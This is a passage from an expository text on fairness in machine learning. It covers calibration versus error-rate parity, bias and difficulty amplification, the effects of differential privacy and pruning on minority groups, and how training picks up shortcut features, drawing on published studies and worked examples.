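If both groups have the same x and the same y but different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximately meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies equally to human judgement, so replacing a model with a judge who estimates probabilities would not avoid it.

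Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions at once, but do not guarantee it. Suppose half the people in each of two groups default. In the first group, half the people have a calibrated score of 0.2 and half have 0.8. In the second, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, again split evenly. A cut-off of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of 20% in the first group and 40% in the second, because the second group's outcomes are harder to predict.

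### Should error rates be equal?

The original 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel; revised 2023) argues that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfairness. It recommends that a decision-maker estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone, set where the benefits of acting equal the costs. Error rates depend on how many people in a group are far above or below the threshold, so they are weak evidence of whether everyone is held to the same standard.

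The revised paper illustrates this with diabetes screening. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67% respectively. They could screen 75% of each group by using thresholds of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. But some Asian Americans at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some White Americans at low risk would have an unnecessary one. Equalising false positive rates would cause the same kind of harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the greatest benefit violates parity in both screening rates and false positive rates.

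Making predictions worse can also equalise false positive rates. Using the Broward data on violent reoffending, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores of Black defendants progressively less informative by replacing different people's scores with their average. The false positive rates became equal when the scores were barely better than random at ranking Black defendants by risk.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* goes further and argues that, of the statistical criteria in the literature, only calibration might be necessary for fairness. A plainly fair and optimal predictor can violate all the others, even with equal base rates. But calibration is not sufficient. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and White applicants within each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated,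 yet the bank can refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Minimising the loss discourages this practice, because discarding useful features raises the loss, but only if the bank collects those features.

Critics of this position mostly accept the mathematics. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. She treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, though not as proof. For COMPAS, that ratio is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for White defendants. The difference might arise because the data are biased, for example if arrest records are an inaccurate measure of who commits crimes, or because the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

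*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) challenges the assumption that people's risks are fixed. If an employer's algorithm rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, women have less reason to apply or to acquire the skills. Unequal error rates could then widen the difference in base rates that produced them. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether calibration deserves special status, since people do not usually think that a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased.

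Corbett-Davies and Goel argue convincingly that unequal error rates are not a good test of whether a model is accurate or applies a consistent standard. Their argument is less convincing as a defence of the burden that unequal error rates create. Diabetes screening mostly affects the patient, so a patient's risk is a good guide to what serves them. Detention harms one person to benefit others, and someone who would not have reoffended gains nothing from the accuracy of the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that a single threshold may be wrong when harms differ between people or fall on others.

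### Disparities that good training leaves in place

Miscalibration between groups means that the model's loss is above L\*. This can happen even when training finds the lowest average loss available, as it did with θ = 0.8 for two groups that needed +1 and −1. More examples, a richer class of models or features that reveal the group can reduce these disparities.

Unequal average scores and unequal error rates can remain after all of those improvements, although better features do help with error rates. Suppose fuller credit histories let the bank give calibrated scores of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. With the same base rates, the false positive rates would be 10% in group A and 4% in group B, and the false negative rates 10% and 23%. Both gaps would be less than half as large as before. The average scores would still be 0.50 and 0.32, because the average of calibrated scores in each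 group equals its default rate. To bring the averages together while the default rates differ, the bank would have to add a fairness constraint to training or adjust the scores afterwards, and accept a higher average loss.

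## When a model's disparity exceeds the disparity in its data

In the loan example, the bank's scores are calibrated, but its refusal rates differ between the groups by more than the default rates do. In group A, 50% of applicants default and the bank refuses 50%. In group B, 32% default and the bank refuses 20%. The gap between the groups is 18 percentage points in defaults and 30 in refusals.

In a simpler case, the extra gap comes entirely from turning scores into decisions. Suppose the bank knows only which of two groups each applicant belongs to, and 70% of one group and 30% of the other default. Log-loss is lowest when the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, which reproduces the 40-point gap in default rates. If the bank refuses everyone with a score above 0.5, it refuses all of the first group and none of the second, so the gap in refusals is 100 points. The data contain no errors, and the scores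 are as accurate as the available information allows.

The cut-off creates the extra 60 points. When the two kinds of mistake have equal losses, 0.5 is the best cut-off, and here it gives the right decision for 70% of applicants. The bank could keep the gap at 40 points by refusing a random 70% of the first group and a random 30% of the second, but then only 58% of its decisions would be right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Of the objective's four parts, the loss on one example is responsible, because it sets the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.8, the bank would refuse nobody and the gap would disappear.

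Better information reduces the effect. With the fuller credit histories from the loan example, which gave scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the bank would refuse 50% of group A and 27.5% of group B. That 22.5-point gap would be much closer to the 18-point gap in the data.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives the size of the effect for the best possible classifier when the features follow a bell curve for each label. It compares how often the classifier predicts a label with how often that label is correct, without dividing cases into groups. If 75% of cases are positive and the centres of the two curves are two standard deviations apart, the classifier predicts positive in 79% of cases. If the centres are only half a standard deviation apart, it predicts positive in 99%. Correcting this excess always lowers accuracy, because the classifier is already the most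 accurate one possible. On a real data set about drug use, where 78% of people had the more common label, a simple classifier overpredicted that label by 12 points.

A similar choice arises when models generate text or images. If a language model gives "he" a probability of 0.7 and "she" 0.3 in sentences about some profession, software that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every time. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that changing the settings of an image generator's sampling procedure, which turns the trained model's outputs into a picture, can raise or lower bias in the pictures without retraining.

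### Measuring bias amplification

Bias amplification means that a model's predictions are more strongly associated with group membership than the labels in its data are. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao et al., 2017) introduced a measure of it for image recognition. For each activity, the paper compared the share of men among the people doing it in the training labels with the share in the model's predictions for new images. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training labels and 16% in the predictions. The share of the more common gender rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object in a second data set. For activities in which one gender already made up more than 70% of the people, the rise was 7.2 points.

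In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found several flaws in this measure. For example, it ignores how common each group is. The second data set has about 2.5 times as many men as women, and men appear in 56% of the images with ovens. Because 56% is more than half, the measure treats ovens as associated with men, although men are less common in those images than in the data set as a whole. The model then predicted even fewer men with ovens, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

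Another flaw is that the measure does not show whether the person's gender influenced the predicted object or the object influenced the predicted gender. For example, men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards but 83% in the predictions. Yet the model predicted too few keyboards in images of men. The excess arose because the model predicted "man" too often when a keyboard was present, so a developer should work on the gender predictor.

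Their directional measure separates the two. To find the influence of the group on the label, it computes, for each group and label,

Δ = (share of the group that the model gives the label) − (share of the group that has the label).

It reverses the sign of Δ where the label is less common in the group than overall, then averages the results. In the simple bank example, Δ is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for the first group and 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 for the second, so the average after the sign change is 0.3. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies automated scoring of English learners, instead subtracts the gap in the data from the gap in the predictions, which would give 0.6 here. Both numbers describe the same excess, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

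Much of the amplification that Zhao and colleagues measured in the second data set came from the model's cut-off for predicting "man". The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the two shares matched on separate validation images, and average amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate remedy, which adjusts all the predictions together to keep the gender ratios close to those in the training data, but it reduced the figure only to 0.021. Large positive and negative values for particular objects can still cancel out to an average near zero.

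Amplification figures also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each on photographs of faces. The designs kept the same ranking by average precision, a measure of accuracy, but their ranges for bias amplification overlapped too much to say which was fairest. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported no error bars.

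A more basic limit is that the measure treats the data as the standard. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly an occupation influenced the pronoun predicted by a program that fills in missing words. For the same predictions, amplification was 0.137 when the standard was equal use of "he" and "she", and −0.125 when it was the 2016 US workforce.

They also found almost no amplification in COMPAS at almost any threshold, although its false positive rates differed greatly by race. They attribute the low amplification to calibration within each group. Calibration cannot be the whole explanation, because the bank example's scores of 0.7 and 0.3 are perfectly calibrated and still produce a large excess after thresholding.

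*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies of large language models typically find stronger biases in the outputs than in the training data. The cause is harder to establish. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, notes that too few studies link imbalances in the data to biases in the model across every stage of training. Later stages, such as training on human preferences, can add or remove bias.

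### An experiment with inverted images

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created groups whose link to the labels they could control. In standard datasets of small images, such as Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-100 (objects and animals), they labeled a random half of the classes positive and the other half negative. They then inverted some images, as in a photographic negative, to form one group and left the rest unchanged as the other.

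Hall and colleagues inverted positive pictures with probability ½ − ε and negative ones with probability ½ + ε, so a larger ε makes the link stronger. At ε = 0.2, 30% of inverted pictures and 70% of the others are positive. These rates match the bank example, but here the model can also use the content of the picture.

The models consistently amplified the bias when ε was between 0 and ½. When ε was 0, the data had no bias to amplify, and amplification was zero. When ε was ½, the group completely determined the label, so the predictions could not be more biased than the data. In that case, amplification was zero on Fashion MNIST and negative on CIFAR-100, where a network trained to detect inversion succeeded only 96% of the time.

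Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers, their width and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. In each case, amplification was unexpectedly lowest at intermediate capacity and higher on either side. They suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, which makes its situation resemble the bank's. A very large network can detect both the object and the inversion, and may use the inversion to make more confident predictions and so reduce the training loss. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

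Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052. Accuracy also kept rising with depth and width after amplification had passed its minimum. A developer who chooses settings by average accuracy will therefore accept some avoidable amplification. I think this effect comes from the class of models, since the data, the loss on each example and the averaging stayed the same. That includes the effect of weight decay, which restricts the class by penalizing large parameters.

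Training time also had a large effect. At ε = 0.3, amplification was strongest early in training. The network soon classified pictures correctly if their label was the usual one for their group, but improved much more slowly on the rest. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network predicted inversion and the object defined the group, early training reduced the bias instead.

A further experiment blended two pictures, one showing the class and one the group. Amplification was negative when the class picture was easier to see and became positive when the group picture was clearly more visible. A cue that is easy to learn therefore has more influence early in training, which also matters for shortcut features. This effect comes from the optimiser, because the same network trained on the same data amplifies more or less depending on when training stops.

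Leino and colleagues describe another effect of the optimiser, which can arise even when both labels are equally common. In their artificial data, each label had one strong feature that predicted it, but many weak features all predicted the same label. With few training examples, gradient descent gave the weak features too much weight, and the model predicted that label too often. The excess shrank as the number of examples grew, so it was partly due to scarce data.

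This kind of amplification can be removed without losing accuracy. Leino and colleagues eliminated 95% of the excess by removing selected features from a network that predicted whether people had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive".

### Difficulty amplification

A model can also widen a gap in accuracy when the groups are equal in size and group membership is not associated with the labels. Suppose a speech recogniser trained only on native speakers gets 95% of their words right, and one trained on the same amount of non-native speech gets 85% right for non-native speakers. A third recogniser, trained on both sets of recordings, gets 94% right for native speakers and 80% for non-native speakers. Joint training therefore widens the gap from 10 points to 14.

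Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, call this difficulty amplification. They define the amplification factor as

k = (accuracy gap with joint training)/(accuracy gap with separate training),

which is 1.4 in the example. The separate models provide a baseline for how difficult each group is for that kind of model. A value of k above 1 means that joint training makes the gap wider than this baseline, and a value below 1 means that it makes the gap narrower.

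Their main experiment used CIFAR-100. One group consisted of two classes that a network could easily tell apart, flowers and aquatic mammals, and the other of a harder pair, medium-sized mammals and carnivores. They combined the pairs into a two-label task with equal numbers of each class. The network, a ResNet-18, eventually classified every training picture in both groups correctly, but on test pictures the accuracy gap between the groups was still larger than when each group was trained on separately.

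Over 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network. Given the uncertainties, the evidence that ResNet-18 amplified the gap is weaker than the evidence that LeNet narrowed it. LeNet's result is not a reason to prefer it, however, because the simpler models had poor accuracy overall. Joint training uses twice as many pictures as training each separate model, but average accuracy was higher with separate training, which suggests that the difference in quantity did not cause the wider gap.

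Within the ResNet-18 design, wider networks had values of k close to 1. k peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1, so stopping early made the amplification worse. Weight decay had almost no effect. A penalty on how sharply the output changes with the input brought k below 1 at every setting Bell and Sagun tried. These results suggest that both the class of models and the optimiser contribute to the amplification. The averaging cannot be giving a larger group more weight here, because the groups are equal in size.

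Bell and Sagun also tested two sets of real photographs. One of them, FairFace, contains faces that annotators labeled by apparent age and race. They gave each of its seven racial groups the same number of images and the same distribution of ages, then trained a ResNet-18 to classify each face into one of nine age ranges. Compared with separate training, joint training widened the accuracy gap between Black-annotated faces and every other group except one, and narrowed the gaps between White-annotated faces and other groups.

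Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from around the world, which Bell and Sagun divided into four groups by household income. The network classified each photograph as one of 138 kinds of object. Joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter and the others, but slightly narrowed the gaps between the richest quarter and the two in the middle. The groups had equal numbers of images but different mixtures of objects, so this test is less controlled than the FairFace one.

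Two remedies reduced the gaps for Black-annotated faces: adding images until the group had 1.6 times as many as each other group, and sampling its existing images twice as often during training. Both give the group more weight in the average loss. With seven groups, its share rises from 14% to about 21% with the extra images and to 25% with oversampling. The extra images reduced the gaps more despite adding less weight, so new examples seem to have helped in a way that repeating the old ones could not.

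These experiments weaken the argument that a balanced data set is enough to prevent disparities. They also show that it is hard to predict which group a model will perform badly on. Bell and Sagun found that the distance between two classes in the data explained only about 6% of the variation in how well ten models separated them.

### A theory for linear models

A model can have unequal losses on groups of equal size. Suppose each person has one feature x, and the right answer is 0 for everyone in the first group and x for everyone in the second. The model outputs w·x, with the same w for both groups. If x has a mean of zero, and a variance of 2 in the first group and 1 in the second, the average squared error is lowest at w = 1/3. The first group's loss is 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22, and the second group's is 1 × (2/3)² = 0.44. The first group has more influence on w because its feature varies more.

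Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derive formulas for a much more general version of this situation. They analyse ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ keeps the weights smaller. The two groups can differ in size, in how much their features vary, in their correct weights and in how much random error their labels contain. The researchers also limit the number of adjustable parameters to represent models of different sizes.

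They compare the same two gaps as Bell and Sagun, using expected squared error instead of accuracy:

ADD = ODD/EDD.

The observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the gap between the groups' errors in one model trained on everyone. The expected difficulty disparity (EDD) is the gap between the errors of two separate models, each trained on one group. The amplification of difficulty disparity (ADD) is ODD divided by EDD, so a value above 1 means that joint training widened the gap. In the small calculation, separate models with unlimited data would have no error, so EDD would be zero and ADD would be undefined. With limited data, both gaps are usually positive.

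The theory predicts amplification in some settings even when the groups are equal in size and their features have no misleading association with the label. Simulations agree closely with the theory. In one set of calculations, with 0.75 features per training example, ADD was generally above 1 for models with more parameters than examples and below 1 for those with fewer. Strong regularisation (a large λ) brought ADD close to 1 in both cases.

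The joint model can have a substantial gap even when ADD is low. Lightly regularised models often have their highest error when they have just enough parameters to fit every training example, including the random errors in the labels. Each separate model is trained on half the data, so it reaches this point at half the joint model's size. EDD can be very large there, which makes ADD small. Evaluations should therefore report both gaps alongside ADD.

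Joint training can also help a group whose labels are unreliable. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then flipped the training labels of 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different errors, while a network trained on both had similar errors on the two colours. The rule for recognising digits was the same for both colours, so the cleaner red labels helped the joint network learn the green digits.

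The formulas apply to linear models with roughly bell-shaped data, in the limit where the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow in proportion. They omit the nonlinear steps that give neural networks most of their flexibility, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms could differ in nonlinear networks. In the theory, longer training corresponds to a smaller λ, and for large models ADD starts near 1, rises and then levels off. This doesn't match Bell and Sagun's experiments, in which k peaked early and then fell. The theory explains how amplification can occur in balanced data, but developers can't yet rely on it to decide when to stop training a neural network.

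### Why small groups need longer training

When groups are unequal in size, training time itself becomes a problem. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part, and prove that if the minority part is small enough, every minimum of the total loss lies close to a minimum of the majority part alone. Gradient descent can first approach the model that suits only the majority, then take a long time to reach a minimum of the total loss because the slopes near that model are small.

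Bachoc and colleagues measured this delay on an image dataset in which the minority made up about 3% of the examples. They trained a ResNet-18 on the majority alone, then continued with all the data. Reaching the corresponding minimum for the full dataset took another 469 passes through the data on average, although the parameters changed by only about 0.6% of their overall size. They note that standard training lasts a few hundred passes. Starting from a majority-only model is artificial, but their analysis suggests that ordinary training can follow a similar path.

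This delay comes mainly from the averaging, which gives the minority's examples a small share of the gradient. How much the delay matters depends on the optimiser, because a model that has not finished training can still be close to the majority-only solution.

### Training with privacy protection

Some developers limit what a model can learn from any one person. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result only slightly. Developers usually achieve it in neural networks by modifying gradient descent. The modified algorithm computes a separate gradient for each example, shrinks ("clips") any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds random noise to the sum.

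Clipping affects a minority even in the earlier single-number example, where training settled on θ = 0.8 because the minority's larger errors had more influence. If clipping limits each example's slope to a size of 1, the minority loses much of that influence, so θ moves to about 0.94 and the minority's loss rises from 3.24 to 3.78. For a single parameter, clipping is equivalent to replacing each example's loss with one that grows more slowly for large errors.

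In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured the effect on handwritten digits. They cut the number of training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. The table compares accuracy on 8 with accuracy on 2.

| Training method | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

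Clipping alone or noise alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of the damage came from the combination. A batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s. Their gradients were large because the model still made many errors on them, but clipping shrank them greatly, and the noise then obscured what remained. More training did not close the gap, while larger batches reduced it. Both weakened the privacy guarantee.

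The same pattern appeared in more realistic tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a gender classifier on 29,500 images of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned faces, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. Private training also reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of 61,000 examples, than for other tweets. Group size was not the only factor. In a test with wildlife photographs, reptiles were relatively rare, but the private model still classified them well.

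Clipping effectively changes the loss on an individual example, while noise changes the optimiser. Both changes do more harm when there are few examples. The networks in these experiments were small by current standards, so the mechanism is more likely than the exact percentages to hold for today's systems.

### Compressing a trained network

Developers compress networks so that they fit on phones and other small devices. Pruning removes parameters, and quantisation stores each one with fewer digits. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested both methods on a network that predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Removing 95% of the parameters reduced overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. They reported the relative increase in each group's errors, from which the rates after pruning follow:

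| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| False negative rate | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

The error rates do not show that pruning mainly harms the rarest group, blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. Hooker and colleagues emphasise the false positive rate, which rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women, and they connect this to the rarity of blond men. But false positives are errors on people who are not blond. False negatives, the errors on blond people, rose more for women than for men, in both percentage points and relative terms. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for each gender. Even before pruning, however, the network missed 63% of blond men.

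The results for age are clearer. The error rate rose from 5.2% to 6.2% for people labelled young and from 5.7% to 7.8% for everyone else, so the gap grew from 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. This change would be hard to detect from overall accuracy, which fell by 1.3 points.

Quantisation did much less damage than pruning, changing the most common prediction for about 400 images, compared with 5,057 at 95% pruning. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) likewise reports that quantisation affects individual classes much less than pruning does. Pruning has its effect by narrowing the class of models, because a network with most of its parameters removed can express fewer functions. Developers who prune a network should therefore remeasure each group's errors, even if the average error has barely changed.

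## Why training picks up shortcut features

Hall and colleagues deliberately added an easily detected cue, inversion, to their images, but ordinary data contain similar cues. Suppose volunteers record a phone's wake word in a quiet studio, while the recordings without it come from people's homes. A model can reach high accuracy on these recordings by detecting background noise, but it will then miss the wake word in a noisy kitchen.

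Background noise is a shortcut feature here, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. The sound of the wake word is a stable feature because it predicts the label across settings.

### Shortcuts, legitimate predictors and proxies

Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on where people will use the model. Water in the background is good evidence that a bird is a waterbird if the model will only sort photographs from the lakes and woods where its training photographs were taken. The same cue becomes a shortcut if people use the model on photographs of birds in zoos. A legitimate predictor therefore doesn't have to cause or define the label, but its relation to the label has to hold wherever people use the model.

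A proxy is a cue that carries information about a protected trait, such as race or gender, and it can predict the outcome reliably across settings. In the earlier example of a bank that scores applicants by postcode, postcode reliably predicts default and is also a proxy for race. Studio noise is a shortcut that need not reveal anything about a protected trait. Data from more settings can expose a shortcut, but a stable proxy will remain as predictive as before.

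### Birds, hair colour and X-rays

Much of the research uses data sets from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. CelebA contains celebrity photographs in which gender predicts hair colour. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are more common in the contradictions.

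Standard networks were fine-tuned on each data set to minimise average loss. Each combination of label and shortcut counts as a group, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

| Data set | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
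| MultiNLI | Entailment with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group, so they had learned the rare examples without learning a rule that worked for new ones. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks with strong weight decay, which kept them from fitting every training example. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while average test accuracy was still 95.7%. Averaging favours the larger groups here, as it did in the single-number example.

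Recent tests still find large gaps. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, report that ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% on Waterbirds and 57.6% on CelebA. Their average accuracy on Waterbirds was only 84.1%, probably because of how they weighted the groups. The mix of birds and backgrounds in the Waterbirds test set differs from that in the training set, as *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out.

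*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray classifier that scores well by associating hospital watermarks with disease. If one hospital treats sicker patients, its watermark predicts illness in the training data but doesn't help the model classify X-rays from a hospital it has never seen.

Low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, Gourabathina and colleagues found that average accuracy was 88.6% but worst-group accuracy was 41.7%. Retraining only the classifier with balanced labels, without using patients' group information, raised worst-group accuracy to 74.6%. Much of the gap therefore seems to arise because some labels are rare.

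### When the shortcut adds information

Suppose a program has to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the handwriting is so poor that a digit's shape indicates the right answer only 75% of the time. In the training data, 90% of the 1s are red and 90% of the 7s are green. For a given digit, the errors in shape and colour are independent. The table gives the best possible results for three models, and their accuracy after the colours swap, so that only 10% of the 1s are red and only 10% of the 7s are green.

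| The model uses | Log-loss | Accuracy | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.56 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 0.33 | 90% | 10% |
| Shape and colour | 0.28 | 90% | 10% |

The model with the lowest loss uses both cues and follows colour whenever they conflict, because colour is the more reliable cue in the training data. More examples from the same source, or a better optimiser, would only bring a model closer to this rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for a broader class of problems, where relying on a shortcut can lower the test loss as long as the test data resemble the training data.

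Training picks up shortcut features because the objective averages the loss over a single setting. That average doesn't distinguish cues that will hold in other settings from cues that won't, so a developer has to supply the distinction, for example by adding data from a setting with different colours.

### When the stable feature is enough

With clear handwriting, shape alone would bring the loss to zero and colour would add nothing. Many standard tests are closer to this situation. A bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, and the colour of a person's hair determines whether they are blond. A few of the recorded labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. But networks still use the background, even though the best possible predictor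 would hardly use it.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduce this failure in artificial data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shortcut z equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. The model receives

x = (10z, y, δ₁, …, δ₂₉₈),

where each δ is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The second input is the label itself, so a model that uses it and ignores the rest is always right. The shortcut is less reliable but ten times larger.

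A linear model, which predicts the label from the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs, was trained on 1,000 examples with log-loss and gradient descent, then tested on data in which z equals y only 10% of the time. Training accuracy reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. The final training loss was about one billionth, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a poor fit.

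Puli and colleagues divide the examples into a shortcut group, where the shortcut feature z gives the right answer, and a leftover group, where it gives the wrong one. Test accuracy was about 90% on the shortcut group and 30% on the leftover group. A model that depended more on the stable feature than on the shortcut would get at least 50% on both. These accuracies imply that the shortcut contributed more than twice as much to the output as the stable feature did. The model had fitted the leftover training examples using their noise, which doesn't help with new examples.

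### Why a maximum margin can favour the shortcut

Puli and colleagues' explanation depends on the margin, which is the label times the model's output. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a larger margin means it is more confident. For a margin m, log-loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights even after every prediction is correct.

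As the weights grow, their relative sizes settle. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if a linear model can classify every training example correctly, the relative sizes of its weights approach those of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

The sum of squares penalizes large weights. To give every example a margin of 1 with the stable feature alone, the model needs a weight of 1, which adds 1² = 1 to the sum. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives the shortcut group the same margin and adds only 0.01. But that weight also gives each leftover example a margin of −1, which the model has to raise by 2 in some other way to reach 1.

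The noise features can raise the margin by the required 2 using only small weights. Each example has its own pattern of 298 random numbers, whose squares add up to about 298, and the patterns of different examples barely overlap. Adding 2/298 times a leftover example's pattern to the noise weights (with the sign reversed if its label is −1) raises its margin by about 2 and adds about 4/298, or 0.013, to the sum of squared weights. With 10 leftover examples, the squared weights for the shortcut and the noise add up to about 0.14. Chance overlaps between the patterns raise this sum somewhat, but it remains well below 1.

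The paper's theorem generalizes this. With high probability, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if there are few enough leftover examples, enough noise inputs and a large enough shortcut. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

But the theorem does not fully explain the experiment. The constants in the proof are so loose that, for 1,000 examples, the theorem requires tens of millions of inputs per leftover example. Also, with the experiment's roughly 100 leftover examples, the recipe above needs weights of size about 1.35, which is larger than using the stable feature alone would need. Learning speed may partly explain the failure. If the weights start at zero, the shortcut's contribution to the output at first grows 80 times as fast as the stable feature's, and gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin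 solution very slowly.

### Losses that even out the margins

A model that uses only the stable feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that no other linear model for these data can do this when there are fewer inputs than examples. Any weight on the shortcut raises the margins of one group and lowers those of the other, and the 298 noise weights cannot exactly cancel that difference for all 1,000 examples.

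They therefore tried four losses that fall as the margin grows to a certain point, then rise. One follows log-loss up to a chosen margin, then continues as its mirror image. Another adds a penalty on the squared output, giving ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λm² for a single example. With λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2, so making a prediction more confident beyond that point raises the loss.

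In the artificial task, the new losses raised test accuracy to or near 100% within 5,000 passes. They also worked for a small neural network, which had stayed below 50% with log-loss. With an ordinary penalty on large weights instead, the linear model got only about half of the test examples right, even at the penalty's best setting. Heavier penalties made the results worse because the shortcut needs smaller weights than the stable feature.

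The next table gives worst-group accuracy on real data when researchers had no group labels for choosing the training settings. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

| Data set | Log-loss | The four new losses |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.5% | 70.3% to 76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 74.5% to 78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.7% | 65.6% to 67.8% |

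The training data, the averaging and the kind of network were the same, so the loss function applied to each example affects how much these models depend on shortcuts. But the figures are averages of only two training runs, and some of the improvement may come from the new losses' separate settings for each label, which allow for unequal numbers of examples. Retraining the classifier with balanced labels, as Gourabathina and colleagues did for X-rays, raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points on CelebA and 7 on Waterbirds without deliberately changing the margins.

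On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of models trained with log-loss also varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both make training unstable enough to stop the margins from growing. The loss curves they show from two runs are consistent with this explanation but are not a controlled test of it.

### Simplicity, starvation and availability

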